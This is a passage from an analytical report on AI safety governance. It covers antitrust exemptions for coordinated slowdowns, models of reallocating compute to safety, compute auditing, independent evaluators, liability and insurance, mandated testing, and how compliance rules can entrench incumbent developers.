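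The administration appears hostile to an exemption, though Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* concerns a broader one that AI companies had sought from Congress and regulators. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse", but they also propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, is also suspicious of chief executives who warn of disaster while acting as if someone else should prevent it. These critics have a point about the companies' motives, but a self-interested company can still be right that a joint delay would reduce risk. Whether an exemption is safe depends on its wording and on who checks the agreements.

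### Guidance or exemption?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities, including prompt answers to companies that ask whether a specific plan is legal. One recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because the authorities can change it more easily than Congress can change a law.

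ProMarket suggests that the Justice Department's existing review letters could keep security coalitions from becoming cartels. Just Security objects that the letters often take months, and that guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Private suits are a serious risk because a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times its losses. The government issued guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks in 2014, but Congress still found it necessary to pass an antitrust exemption the next year. The Just Security piece is by people who helped develop the Banks–Schiff proposal, so it isn't neutral, but the precedent is relevant. Lawfare suggests the 2015 law as a model.

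Guidance is probably enough for developers to exchange test results and warn each other about attacks. It offers much less protection for an agreement to delay, which directly restricts what customers can buy. A compulsory speed limit would avoid most of this difficulty, because companies that obey the same law don't have to agree with each other. It would also cover developers who refuse to join an agreement. One of the Chamber's experts recommended regulation in advance for a similar reason. The drawback is that officials, who know less than the developers, would have to choose the limit.

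### Who should give up compute for safety?

A law could require developers to spend more compute on safety instead of limiting their speed directly. Gan asks whether that compute should come from serving customers or from capability research. Gan's model starts with one developer that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. A regulator wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting how much service customers lose and how late each new capability may arrive.

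Only cutting capability research gives safety researchers more time, because it delays new capabilities. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when that research is complete. Which source of chips does less harm therefore depends on how many of those freed chips can serve customers afterwards.

Gan's main case lets customers lose 11.5 percent of their services during the period. The value of services rises with the square root of compute, so a steady cut of that size would reduce the customers' share from 45 to about 35 percent:

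√(35.2/45) ≈ 0.885.

Gan finds that customers are the cheaper source if their share will exceed 63.5 percent once the research is finished. At exactly that share, completion would improve their services by

√(63.5/35.2) − 1 ≈ 34 percent.

If all the research chips could switch to serving customers, the customers' share would reach 95 percent, and the chips for extra safety work should come from that share. If none could switch, the customers' share would return to 45 percent. Customers would then lose little by waiting, and some of the chips for safety work should come from capability research too.

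The answer also changes if capability research already uses more than about 64 percent of compute, because taking compute from a larger share causes less delay. Gan cites one frontier developer's accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that the compute for safety should come from capability research. That 73 percent presumably includes safety research and other internal work, so it doesn't prove that capability research alone is above the threshold. The case for cutting research is also stronger when the safety programme is larger. If customers could lose 34.5 percent of their services, cutting research does less harm, however many chips they could use later.

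In the main case, safety depends little on whether the compute comes from customers or from capability research. Taking it only from customers, and using most of it early, brings the chance of catastrophe within one percentage point of the lowest that Gan found by also cutting research. But the model represents rivals only as a deadline. Under real competition, a common cut to capability research would slow everyone, which taking compute from customers would not do. This gives a regulator worried about racing a further reason to choose the cut.

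A regulator that promises both a limit on total danger and a date by which a capability must arrive may have to break one of those promises if safety research proves less productive than expected. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan examines when the two are compatible.

### Auditing compute

Limits on compute are useless if a developer can relabel its work. Dean and Larsen propose a procedure for checking:

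1. The developer logs every job on its chips, including who started it, when it ran, which chips it used, and the code and data or the model involved.
2. Software and human reviewers sort the jobs into categories such as capability research, safety classifiers and serving customers. They convert different chips into a common unit and estimate how many stood idle.
3. The developer publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 projects from outside capability research. It picks the projects at random, giving those that use more compute a greater chance.
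4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample would catch large deceptions more reliably than small ones. Suppose 10 percent of the compute reported as outside capability research really went to capability research, and the auditor always recognised a mislabelled project. A sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project. If only 2 percent of the compute were mislabelled, the chance would be 45 percent.

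Dean and Larsen consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give developers strong reasons to evade it. They worry most about work on computers outside the audit and about mislabelled research. They think auditors using stronger measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. That would be accurate enough for their example of a slowdown, in which capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute. It may be too rough for monitoring safety budgets, since Anthropic's reported safety share was about 6 percent of its research compute.

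One proposal is to include the figures in the safety framework that California already requires, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties. The main drawback is that competitors could learn what a developer was working on from logs detailed enough for an auditor. Auditors would therefore need strict security, and the public would see only totals and summaries.

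### Evaluators the developer can't choose

The pollution trial in Gujarat changed who picked and paid the auditors, and a similar scheme for AI could start with pooled funding. A levy of 0.1 percent on Anthropic's and OpenAI's annualised revenue would raise about $105 million a year, more than the $71 million in commitments METR raised in six months. Small developers would pay little, because the levy is proportional to revenue. An independent board could then assign and rotate evaluators.

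Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or hacking risks. A board could keep a list of qualified teams for each subject and pick from it at random. Public money would help train more teams, but they would still need access to the models.

The law would also need to guarantee that access. In the earlier example, a fault cost $30 million to fix and $100 million if it became public. Refusals and redactions together cut the chance of publication from 80 to 20 percent. If the developer could no longer refuse access but could still suppress half the findings, the chance would be 40 percent. Ignoring the fault would then cost $40 million on average, so the developer would fix it. A law could raise that cost further by letting evaluators publish their conclusions freely and requiring an official, instead of the developer,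 to approve each redaction.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registers of frontier models and "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the required results and licenses private regulators, and developers must hire one of them. Competition between regulators could produce better methods than a government department would. But vehicle-testing stations in New York and Chile also competed under government licences, and they more often passed polluting cars when they had rivals. A regulatory market would therefore need frequent rechecks, or a rule that prevents developers from choosing their regulator.

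Congress has considered outside checks. A House draft from June 2026 included independent audits, with a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The industry group NetChoice objected that the audits could endanger trade secrets. The SAFE AI Act, a later proposal that is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

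### Charging for harm to strangers

Liability, unlike these audits, gives a developer a reason to prevent harm it would not otherwise pay for, if victims can prove what caused the harm and the developer has enough money to compensate them. American victims can already sue under ordinary negligence and product law, though they may struggle to show which safeguard was missing. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would let users or the government sue over deaths, illness, property damage and financial injury caused by AI models, according to PYMNTS. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In Europe, a revised product liability directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026.

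Compulsory insurance could strengthen the incentive to prevent harms larger than a developer's assets. In the earlier example, a $10 billion accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a $20 million safeguard halves that chance. A start-up with $1 billion had no financial reason to buy the safeguard. If the law required it to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million a year, or $50 million with the safeguard. After paying for the safeguard, the start-up would save $30 million a year.

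This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard exists and how well it works, so it again depends on outside evaluation. Insurers also have almost no history from which to price the risk of an AI catastrophe, and some have tried to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A possible model is American nuclear power, where each reactor's owner buys about $500 million of insurance and all the owners must contribute to a much larger pool after a serious accident. That gives each owner a reason to watch the others. A pool of five AI developers might lead them to watch each other in the same way, but it could cover only part of a trillion-dollar loss.

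In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a charge that would not require a government. An intermediary would arrange for developers to share compute or data, charge a fee equal to the harm that faster progress is expected to cause, and spend the money on alignment research. If a deal raised the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the fee would be $1 billion. Developers would join only if the fee were lower than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. Because the fee rises with the expected harm, developers would be most tempted to avoid it on the most dangerous deals. Kapelko expects the threat of exclusion from later deals to prevent this, and shows that the scheme can fail if the research it funds also makes models more capable.

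### Rules that require tests

Governments can instead make developers look for dangers before anyone is harmed. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue in most cases. For a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the maximum fine could be about $2 billion.

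California's law relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. If a week's delay would cost it $130 million, a $1 million fine gives it little financial reason to finish a test, although bad publicity and repeated violations could add to the cost. A comparable New York law takes effect in January 2027.

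California's definition of a frontier model also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Their developer may still have duties because of a larger model, but a threshold that misses leading models should be replaced with one based on what models can do.

Federal law has no equivalent yet, although members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The June House draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). According to Transformer, none of the three main proposals before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER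 Act would create a regulator but set no binding safety standards. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Requiring approval before release would be the strongest check on harm to strangers. Companies would also lose less by being cautious, because their rivals would have to wait too. But if the regulator had too few staff, the requirement could delay useful models for months. In Tsoy's model, a required standard makes products safer only if it exceeds what companies would already do.

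### Do compliance costs protect incumbents?

Opponents of safety rules often argue that only large companies can afford them. The investment firm a16z (2026), which backs many start-ups, wrote that small companies may abandon useful activities when rules are complex or unclear. Its comment was about antitrust rules and gave no figures for safety rules, but the reasoning applies to both.

Evidence from other fields supports part of the charge that regulation favors large companies. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office found that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that soon after a European privacy law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers and tended to drop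 the smaller ones. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 percent.

Nobody appears to have published what the new AI laws cost a frontier developer, but we know how much labor some of the necessary work takes. METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. At $1 million per person-year, that is roughly $500,000, excluding Anthropic's own staff time and the tokens. OpenAI's monitoring costs much more, but the cost is proportional to the compute it covers, so a smaller developer would pay less.

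A flat compliance cost of $5 million a year for every developer would be less than a hundredth of a percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue and about 6 percent of the cost of one training run of 10²⁶ operations. The burden would be heavier for smaller developers, but it would seldom decide whether a company could enter the market, because compute costs so much more. Exemptions would protect smaller firms, and PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a federal draft that would not directly cover most businesses that only use AI.

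Compulsory insurance is a more serious barrier to entry. A $100 million premium would keep out many start-ups, even ones whose models were no more dangerous than Anthropic's. If a start-up's model could cause a $10 billion accident, though, the premium only makes the start-up pay for a risk it would otherwise impose on strangers. Requiring $10 billion of cover for a harmless model would protect incumbents without making anyone safer.

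The content of a rule can exclude rivals more effectively than the cost of complying with it. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring feared competition from plastic pipe, which a safety association was about to approve. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval, and won by four votes. The US Supreme Court later upheld an antitrust verdict against one of the makers. Frontier developers could similarly press for rules that suit their own products, such as a requirement for central monitoring that no open-weight model could meet.

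Concentration makes this kind of capture easier. If a weaker rule would save the industry $1 billion, each of five equal developers would gain $200 million and have good reason to pay for lobbying. If there were a hundred equal developers, each would gain $10 million and might leave the lobbying to others. A regulator may also need to hire from the few companies that understand frontier models, and its staff may hope to return to them. Limits on moving between the regulator and these companies would reduce this conflict of interest but make experts harder to recruit.

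Inspection is cheaper when there are few developers. Placing ten permanent inspectors at each of five developers would take 50 people, which is small for a government office but more than METR's entire staff in September 2026.
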